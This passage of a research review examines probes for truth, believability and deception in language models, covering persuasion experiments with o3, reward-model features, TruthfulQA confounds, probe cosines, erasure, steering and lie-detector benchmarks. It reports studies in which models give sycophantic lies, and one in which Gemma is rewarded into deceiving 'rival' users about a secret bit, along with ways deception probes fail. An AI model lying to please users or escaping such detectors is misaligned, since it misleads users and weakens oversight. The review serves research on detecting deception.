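In both models, the facts of the story tended to override the character's belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports a similar tendency when models are asked to confirm that a user holds a belief the user has just stated. If the belief is false, they often correct it instead. Adding a single instruction improved accuracy, so part of the problem is how models interpret the question. The models also attended more to the stated belief when they made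 this mistake, and suppressing that attention recovered some of the accuracy in at least one model.

Noor's belief depends on what she saw, not on what anyone told her. To predict persuasion, a model would also have to represent how a message changes a belief, and these stories don't test for that.

### Persuading without asking

A model might not need any of this to persuade people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, in a game where a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knows five of nine facts about the proposals and initially prefers a different one. Learning two particular facts would make it choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all nine would make it choose the third proposal. The persuader therefore benefits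 from knowing what the target knows and values. The persuader could see this information in half of the games and had to ask for it in the other half.

The first target was a bot that followed its assigned values exactly and never volunteered information. The second group of targets were people playing assigned roles, and the third were people with their own values. These were the success rates:

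| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, visible | Human persuaders, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better against the bot than a persuader disclosing facts at random when the information was hidden. It succeeded about half the time against people with assigned values, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot, given the same disclosures as these people, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 per cent of the games.

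o3 may still have represented its targets. People often volunteered what they wanted, such as by asking which option was best for the environment. They could also go along with the persuader when two options looked equally good, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. o3 used the target's knowledge and values well when it could see them. It mainly failed to find them out for itself, which newer models may do better. The samples were also small, with o3 playing 18 to 43 games in each condition with human targets.

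The results suggest that a model can persuade readers without working out what they think. With the information hidden, o3 gave people with assigned values an average of 4.4 facts per game, while human persuaders gave 1.9. Offering plenty of information may be enough to convince many people. A detector that looks for a representation of the reader's beliefs could miss this kind of persuasion.

### Reward models as predictors of approval

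Training on human preferences is one possible source of such habits. It often relies on a reward model, a language model that has been changed to output a single score for a reply. Its training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the standard loss for a pair:

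L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

If a reward model scores the preferred reply 2 and the other reply 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. The loss doesn't depend on which reply is true, so when raters prefer a convincing false reply to an awkward true one, training raises the false reply's score. The reward model therefore learns to predict approval, and it should represent credibility to the extent that raters reward it.

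Researchers look inside reward models with sparse autoencoders, in which only a few of the components, or features, are active for any one activation h:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constant b to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the features in z, so each feature's contribution is visible. GPT-4o then described the features based on texts that activated them. Two features that raised the score were "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", the latter covering themes such as privacy and respect.

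Other work has used these features to change or build reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) compares replies in different formats or styles to find format-related features, then suppresses them. *SparseRM* (2025) uses preference-related features to train a much smaller reward model.

A feature's name is only a guess about what it detects. Two of the three published examples for the "calculations and programming" feature end with a boxed final answer, so the feature might partly detect finished solutions. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) investigated this kind of ambiguity in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, though not inside a reward model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts.

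A selected group of features separated "good reasoning" from "bad reasoning" with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means complete separation. But 99 per cent of the good attempts contained a boxed answer, and only 69 per cent of the bad ones did. A classifier given only an attempt's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it contained a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups.

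Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete. Their evidence supports the warning but supports "mostly" less well. The 0.70 was uncertain by ±0.20. A word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed the cues about structure and final answers, so the groups must have differed in other ways too, perhaps in topic or even in the quality of the reasoning.

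### Misconceptions as test items

TruthfulQA is the usual source of popular misconceptions for separating truth from credibility, but its true and false answers also differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it labelled 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly. Negation contributed most, which makes sense because the right response to a myth is often a denial.

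A language model then wrote 131 new pairs of answers about similar misconceptions with the style reversed, so that the false answers contained denials and hedges and the true ones were plain assertions. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's internal representations of TruthfulQA answers picked the true answer in only 26.7 per cent of these pairs, where guessing would give 50. After training on 476 TruthfulQA pairs chosen to remove the difference in style, it picked the true answer in 45.0 per cent. This helped in eight of the nine models tested, and the best reached 73.3 per cent.

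This casts some doubt on the high TruthfulQA scores that Cho and colleagues reported, including an AUROC of 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. They checked that answer length could not explain their results and that probes still worked on paraphrased answers. But they did not examine negation, and a paraphrased denial is usually still a denial. HaluEval, another of their datasets, has a similar problem. Probes trained on it reached 0.99, but Namjoo and colleagues reached 0.973 with the six wording features alone, because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

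Matching the style of true and false answers would still not rule out a signal for well-known myths. In early datasets, credible-sounding statements were true and implausible ones were false. TruthfulQA tends to reverse this, so the labels for truth and credibility still largely determine each other.

### Believability with truth held fixed

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains a probe on people's ratings of believability while holding truth fixed. In a related result, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe separating falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe.

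The missing experiment would need equal numbers of statements in each of the four combinations of truth and believability. People would rate how readily they would accept each statement before learning whether it was true. Researchers would then select true and false statements with the same distribution of ratings and match them for topic, length and negation.

They would train one probe on the truth labels and another on the ratings, and test each with the other property held fixed:

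| Probe | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | True against false, among believable statements | True against false, among hard-to-believe statements |
| Believability | Believable against hard to believe, among truths | Believable against hard to believe, among falsehoods |

If both probes did well in both tests, the activations would contain information about each property that the other property could not explain. If only the believability probe did well, earlier truth probes might have been detecting believability. With 200 test statements in each of the four groups, a probe that scored statements at random would have an AUROC within about 0.06 of 0.5 in 95 per cent of tests, so the tests could detect even a modest signal.

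The hardest part would be finding suitable statements. Truths that people doubt are often obscure, and the model may never have learned them, so researchers would first have to check that it has by asking several neutral questions. Popular errors are also common in training text, so a believability probe might measure familiarity instead. Matching the statements for likelihood would reduce that risk.

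The same statements could also test whether the model represents particular readers. Researchers could collect ratings from children and from science teachers, then name one group or the other in the prompt. For a statement that the two groups rate differently, the believability score should move towards the named group's rating, and the truth score should not change.

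## Comparing directions by geometry, erasure and steering

After training one probe on truth and another on believability, a researcher still has to check whether the two detect the same thing. The simplest check is to measure the angle between their directions. Researchers can also erase the information one probe uses and see whether the other still works, or steer the model with each direction and compare the effects. These checks can give different results, because the direction that best detects a property is often not the one that best changes it.

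### Two kinds of cosine

The ordinary cosine similarity of two probes with weights a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This treats every dimension alike, although activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. A weight on a dimension that barely varies has little influence on a probe's scores, but it affects the angle as much as any other weight. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by taking into account how much the data vary:

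cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations for the test statements. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 10 and 0.1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Then

cos = (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8

cos_Σ = (10 × 1 − 0.1 × 9) / (10 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.83

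The probes rank statements in much the same order, even though the ordinary cosine makes them look nearly opposite. A typical statement lies about 3.2 from the average in the first dimension and only 0.3 in the second, so the scores depend mostly on the first dimension. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things. This includes the near-zero cosine that Miao and Ungar found between probes for stated confidence and accuracy.

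A high weighted cosine can also mislead, because it depends on the test statements. Suppose a model has one dimension for truth and another for credibility, each equal to +1 or −1. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) then read separate properties. But if half the statements are true, half are credible, and the two labels agree on 90 per cent of them, the weighted cosine is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If all four combinations of truth and credibility are equally common, it is 0. The weighted cosine can therefore help to separate truth from credibility only if the two are already separated in the test data.

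It also applies only to detection. Steering along (1, 3) pushes an activation in the opposite direction on the second dimension from steering along (1, −3), and later layers may respond strongly to that dimension even though it rarely varies.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far truth probes transfer between very different kinds of statement. They used five kinds of truth:

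| Kind | Example of a true or honest statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. |

They also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they first had the chat model Llama-3.3-70B answer multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then gave it the same questions with a biography of an expert user and the answer that user favoured. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the honest comparison, the user favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

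For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. False statements counted as honest because they followed this instruction, and true statements counted as lies.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. On the two sets of lies, however, truth probes scored only about 0.55. Transfer in the other direction also failed, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. (Transfer between sycophantic lying and the other kinds was better in base models.)

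The score of 0.28 partly reflects the labels. If the model represented only factual truth and ignored the instruction to be dishonest, a probe trained on the inverted labels would learn the truth direction backwards and score 0 on ordinary statements. If the model instead represented only whether a statement was honest in the inverted sense, the probe would score 1.

A probe trained on all the domains did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though training on a single domain fails to find it. They propose that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

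But joint training can succeed without any shared feature. Suppose true and false factual statements have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers under social pressure have activations (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the facts has direction (1, 0) and scores every honest or sycophantic answer 0, so its AUROC on those answers is 0.5. A probe trained on both sets has direction (1, 1) and classifies everything correctly. This example reproduces the failed transfer and successful joint training seen in the real data, even though its "general" direction is only the sum of two unrelated ones.

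The joint probe has to respond to the instruction as well as the facts, because it must score ordinary true statements high and true statements by the pretend liar low. "Honest in context" would therefore describe what it detects better than "true".

### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer so well

The weighted cosine between two probes predicted how well one would work on the other's data, with an R² of 0.98 across pairs of domains. The ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. Ying and colleagues say that geometry explains which probes transfer.

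A later proof suggests that this is less of an explanation than it seems. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, showed that both quantities depend on a single number s, the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the two groups are equal in size, the scores follow a bell curve, and the new domain's own probe separates its data very well, then

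AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both columns rise steeply at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship held in three models and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as predicting an author's gender, with R² always above 0.93. For the ordinary cosine, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

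The weighted cosine is therefore nearly equivalent to the transfer score, and it doesn't explain why a truth probe fails on sycophantic lies. Computing it also requires labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUROC directly. Its main use is to correct the false impression that a low ordinary cosine gives. Even then, it works best with probes like logistic regression. With difference-of-means probes as the reference, R² fell to 0.79.

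### Erasing what a probe uses

Erasure asks what information remains once the part one probe relies on has gone. Ying and colleagues used two methods. The older one comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, and is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a probe w, removes that direction from every activation,

h′ = h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

and trains a new probe on what is left. Several rounds are usually necessary, because other directions can still predict the label. Each round adds a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

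Ying and colleagues extracted directions in stages, first from all the domains combined, then from groups of related domains, and finally from each domain alone. The first general direction classified 85 to 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked well in every domain. The directions extracted last worked on their own domain but were near chance on most others.

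It is tempting to count these directions as separate truth features, but a single feature can produce several. Take the earlier example in which truth adds (1, 0), falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated property adds (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which separates true from false perfectly. INLP removes it, leaving only the perpendicular direction (1, 1):

| Activation | Label | Score on (1, −1) | Score on (1, 1) |
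|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | true | 1 | 5 |
| (−1, −2) | true | 1 | −3 |
| (1, 2) | false | −1 | 3 |
| (−3, −2) | false | −1 | −5 |

Three of the four true-false pairs are still in the right order along the remaining direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. INLP would produce a second, weaker truth direction, although the model has only one truth feature.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove everything a linear probe could use in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. Their method equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the data. For a label with two values, the formula reduces to

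h′ = h − δ (w · (h − μ)) / (w · δ)

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, w = Σ⁻¹δ is the probe that best separates the classes, and μ is the overall average. The formula reads the label with w but makes the change along δ. In the example, w points along (1, −1) and δ is (2, 0). The true activation (3, 2) and the false activation (1, 2) both move to (2, 2), and the other two both move to (−2, −2). The unrelated property survives intact, and nothing about truth remains.

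Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and then retrained probes on the others. Probes for the erased kind dropped to chance accuracy, while the rest still classified their own domains almost perfectly. However, the retrained probes transferred to some domains and failed completely on others where transfer had worked before the erasure. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for directions shared by some domains but not all.

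The patchy transfer is better evidence for this than the accuracy that remains after erasure. If two domains have similar but not identical truth directions, erasing one leaves a small part of the other, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that can be enough for a newly trained probe to use. Patchy transfer is harder to explain by a single shared feature. But some of the narrow directions may have little to do with truth. A language model wrote most of the false statements, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced subtle cues. A cue found in only one dataset would look like a domain-specific truth direction.

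### Why the general direction steers badly

To see whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5 per cent more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7 per cent less likely relative to the wrong one. The domain-specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

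The sum of two unrelated directions would behave like this. In the earlier example, (1, 1) detects truth in facts and honesty under pressure equally well. But steering along it while the model answers a factual question also moves the activation along the social-pressure dimension, which has no bearing on the facts. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and their finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one supports it.

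All these effects were small. They were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one, so steering mostly reinforced correct answers the model would have given anyway.

Even within a single domain, the best probe need not be the best direction to steer with. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between the two:

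w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

Σ_W is the covariance within the true and false groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives less weight to dimensions where activations vary for unrelated reasons, as logistic regression does. When λ is very large, the direction becomes the difference of means, δ.

Stronger steering nearly always has a larger effect, so the comparison matched directions by their side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about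 equally well, and a direction between them did better than either, although much of that advantage disappeared when the same texts were used for both probing and steering.

The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, where true and false answers differ in style. Part of the best probe's accuracy may therefore come from wording, and steering along a wording feature would do little to change which answer the model prefers. That could widen the gap between probing and steering for truthfulness, but it would not explain why the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means for sentiment too.

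Directions transferred from one model to another showed a similar split. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models, using only neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred difference of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truth and sentiment texts worse than neutral text.

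### Factual truth leaking into judgements of validity

Bertolazzi and colleagues used both geometry and steering to study logical arguments. They called a conclusion "plausible" if it was true in the real world, and did not ask anyone how believable it was. The study therefore measures how factual truth influences judgements of validity, not how credible a conclusion seems to a reader.

The content effect, which was 0.348 in Qwen2.5-32B, measures the size of that leak. Across ten models and several prompts, the content effect was larger when the directions for validity and truth were more closely aligned. After controlling for whether the model reasoned step by step, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine between the directions corresponded to an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10).

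In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where steering with the other task's direction flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts. The models' representations of truth and validity evidently share a component that controls the answer.

Their overlap may be fairly superficial. The activations come from the position just before the model writes its one-word verdict, and steering works best in late layers, where the model is choosing that word. "True" and "valid" are close in meaning, so the overlap could be a signal for approving the statement rather than a confusion between facts and logic. The validity direction has low cosines with the directions for the two unrelated tasks, which rules out a signal common to all two-way choices but not one common to words of approval. An approval signal would also explain why step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect but not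 the cosine.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation for judging truth from the average activation for judging validity, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result at one layer while the model judged validity. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

The vector is a difference between two tasks and contains no information about which arguments are valid or which conclusions are true. It may therefore work more like a stronger reminder to judge the logic than a way of disentangling the two concepts, which is how the researchers describe it. Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent, so the model still made nearly as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true. The researchers chose the layer by its results,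 which probably makes the figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would.

The conclusions in the data concern everyday categories such as dogs, cars and trees, so the true ones are easy to believe and many of the false ones are absurd. The results could therefore look the same if judgements of validity were influenced by a conclusion's credibility to a reader rather than its truth.

### What orthogonality, failed transfer and steering can prove

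When two directions are at right angles, a push along one does not move the activation along the other, but the model may still compute the two properties together. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the signal for a user's false claim with the signal for a false statement on its own. Trained probes for the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. The difference-of-means directions were much closer, with cosines between 0.44 and 0.73 in six models. Largely the same attention heads produced both signals, including 13 of the 15 most important heads in Gemma-2-2B. Switching off these 13 heads raised the model's rate of agreeing with users' false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own stayed at about 70 per cent.

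The same heads can also write different directions. Pandey studied agreement on matters of opinion, where no answer is correct, and found that many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

When a probe fails to transfer to new data, another direction might still work on both datasets. Pandey's difference-of-means probes for sycophancy transferred to false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. Ying and colleagues found only 0.59 to 0.62 between their sycophancy set and other kinds of truth in chat models. Pandey's explanation is that a fully trained probe also picks up features specific to its own task. That may be right, but the studies differ in other ways. Pandey read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, while Ying and colleagues read them during the reply and used only questions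 on which the model had given in to the user. A fourth model in Pandey's study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached only 0.61 even with the difference-of-means probe.

Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not which property it represents or whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. Some answers also change when the model is steered in almost any direction. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Only the difference can be attributed to the direction itself, so a steering result without such a comparison is hard to interpret.

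## Confounds that can pass for a truth direction

Angles, erasure and steering can show that two probes differ, but not what either one measures, which depends largely on the training labels. If another property matches truth on every training example, a probe can measure that property instead and still score perfectly on held-out examples of the same kind.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

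Jayabahu, who calls this problem perfect aliasing, demonstrated it with a small game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, which makes four kinds of trial:

| Speaker | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
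| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Truth and the prescribed answer have the same labels on the ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. A researcher might reasonably train a truth probe on these trials, but training on the prescribed answer would give the same probe.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Suppose the probe scores a rival trial with bit 1 at 0.2 and one with bit 0 at 0.9. It has ranked this pair wrongly for truth and correctly for the prescribed answer. Every such pair is right for one label and wrong for the other, and a tie counts as half for both, so on rival trials

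AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

This holds for any ally-trained probe, regardless of what the model represents. A probe with an AUROC near 0 for truth therefore has an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu rewarded the chat model Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The model had to reply in a code of two letters that changed from trial to trial, so the letter alone did not reveal the bit. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000.

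On its own, the 0.006 could mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The 1.000 shows that the bit was still represented. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role reproduces that pattern, so the second probe must be reading some other trace of the bit.

A probe can invert when aliasing is perfect, but it doesn't always. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on the same task, learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false by chance. Probes trained on ally trials still ranked the rival trials mostly by truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even where the probe inverted at the last layer, probes at earlier layers could read the bit correctly. Mallen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their quirky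 models.

The experiment's prompt states the bit, which was readable by layer 4, so the successful probe may only be detecting a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which a copied word would not explain. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

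The other limit is that the mixed probe was trained on about 700 examples and the ally-trained probe on about 350. More ally trials could not have resolved the ambiguity, because their labels would still have matched. But without a comparison at equal size, it is unclear how much the extra data helped the mixed probe. Being able to read the bit with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful.

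### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to know whether a new prompt or further training has changed how a model represents truth. They can train a new probe in each condition and compare the scores, or train one probe in a reference condition and apply it unchanged to the others.

Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of an instruction about how to treat rivals. The mildest asked the model to consider whether revealing the bit was wise, and the firmest required it to lie every time. The model's weights never changed. One version served as the reference, and these were the AUROCs for truth on rival trials across the other 14:

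| Ally-trained probe | Lowest | Highest | Version with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each version | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| Frozen from the reference version | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

For the version in the last column, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, so both would have passed the usual check on a probe. But they ranked the same rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

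The frozen scores suggest that the probes changed much more than the information they were reading, although the refitted scores alone would suggest that some prompts invert the model's representation of truth. Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread in refitted scores. Two prompt versions that led the model to lie to rivals equally often, about 80 per cent of the time, had refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

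A frozen probe can fail if the information moves to a different direction. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the version where a reward-trained Gemma had to infer it, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. It is therefore safest to report scores for both frozen and newly trained probes.

### When the prompt reveals the label

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie. The label is meant to record whether the model lied, but the probe could simply learn which instruction was present. If the two instructions appear equally often, in situations where the dishonest one calls for a lie, these labels agree at a rate of

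agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. A perfectly obedient model gives an agreement of 1, and then no test on its answers can separate the two labels. In one of Jayabahu's examples, Gemma never lied under the honest instruction and lied 89 per cent of the time under a mild dishonest one, so the agreement was 0.945. Only 5.5 per cent of the trials could then distinguish lying from being told to lie. Collecting 25 of them would take about 450 trials.

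Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset to study this kind of problem in lie detectors. It contains 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get it wrong. The characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The prompts describe the character but don't dictate the answers. One researcher checked all the questions by hand.

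If each response follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone, because every assistant answer is true and every character answer is false. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character's prompt. For example, the correct answer about the Moon landing appears as the reply of a "staunch conspiracy theorist". The probe then has to distinguish the two answers by something other than the prompt.

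The comparison still isn't neutral under the shared prompt, because the false answer is now more likely than the true one and is also the one that complies with the prompt. When the answers followed their own prompts, the true answer had the higher average log-probability in 83 per cent of pairs. A probe for likelihood would therefore look fairly good on the original dataset and bad under the shared prompt.

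### Setting truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues then built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one other property:

- *Likelihood:* the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and nearly all the replies are wrong. It then reads a correct or an incorrect answer to the next question. The incorrect answer was the more likely one in every pair.
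- *Persona belief:* the prompt says that the character Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The two replies give 42 and 13.
- *Compliance:* the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer is in square ones, "[11]". Other prompts demand round brackets, so neither shape is always right.

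A probe that tracks the competing property instead of truth should score near 0. In the likelihood test, though, each question comes with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the reply matches that line, much as Jayabahu's probe could read a copy of the stated bit.

The study compared eight designs from earlier work with a new one. (One of the earlier designs appears in two versions.) They differ mainly in their training data. For example, the "Did you lie?" probe comes from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, who ask the model that question after its reply and read the activation at its yes or no. Another probe learns from true and false replies to the same prompt, and another from the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the single question "Are you being deceptive?" These are AUROCs for truth in Llama 3.3 70B:

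| Training data | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
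| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Four of the five older probes in the table have similar scores with the original prompts, but two of those four fall below chance under the shared prompt. One of those two was trained with instructions that predicted the label. The score of the probe trained on replies to the same prompt barely changes, as one would expect if it had learned to ignore the prompt.

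The compliance column is harder to interpret. Most of the older probes scored a wrong answer in the required brackets higher than a correct answer in the wrong brackets, which suggests that obedience strongly affects their scores. But two of the probes that did worst on brackets did well under the shared prompt, where the true answer is also the disobedient one. The model may represent following a formatting rule and staying in character differently, so the bracket test is a poor guide to how well a probe will work on role-play.

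A probe can pass a single test without detecting truth. One that gave high scores to disobedience, for example, would do very well on the compliance test. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe had an AUROC of 0.956 on that test but ranked most of the ordinary answers backwards.

### Why the new probe does better

The new probe learns from true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, including negated ones. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with a system prompt that calls for the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The correct "Yes" then violates the instruction and is also very unlikely, since the model gives the requested answer more than 99 per cent of the probability shared between the two answers. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would get these examples wrong during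 training.

Changing one part of the design at a time shows where the improvement under the shared prompt came from:

| Design | AUROC under the shared prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at their last token | 0.607 |
| Plain statements, read at the token that ends a turn | 0.898 |
| Statements in chat format, read at that token | 0.885 |
| The same, with questions that demand the wrong answer | 0.975 |

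Most of the gain over the original truth probe came from changing where the researchers read the activation. The added questions account for the last 0.09 of that gain and the entire rise from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test.

The new probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are partly a result of its training questions, which set truth against those same two properties, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The chat-format probe scored 1.000 on likelihood without those questions. The new probe's score on persona belief is better evidence of generalisation, since nobody in the training data has a private belief, but three older probes matched it. The best evidence for the new probe is its score of 0.976 under the shared prompt, because its training included no characters. It does worst on characters from fiction. In Gemma 3, its AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.693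 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, compared with an average of 0.900.

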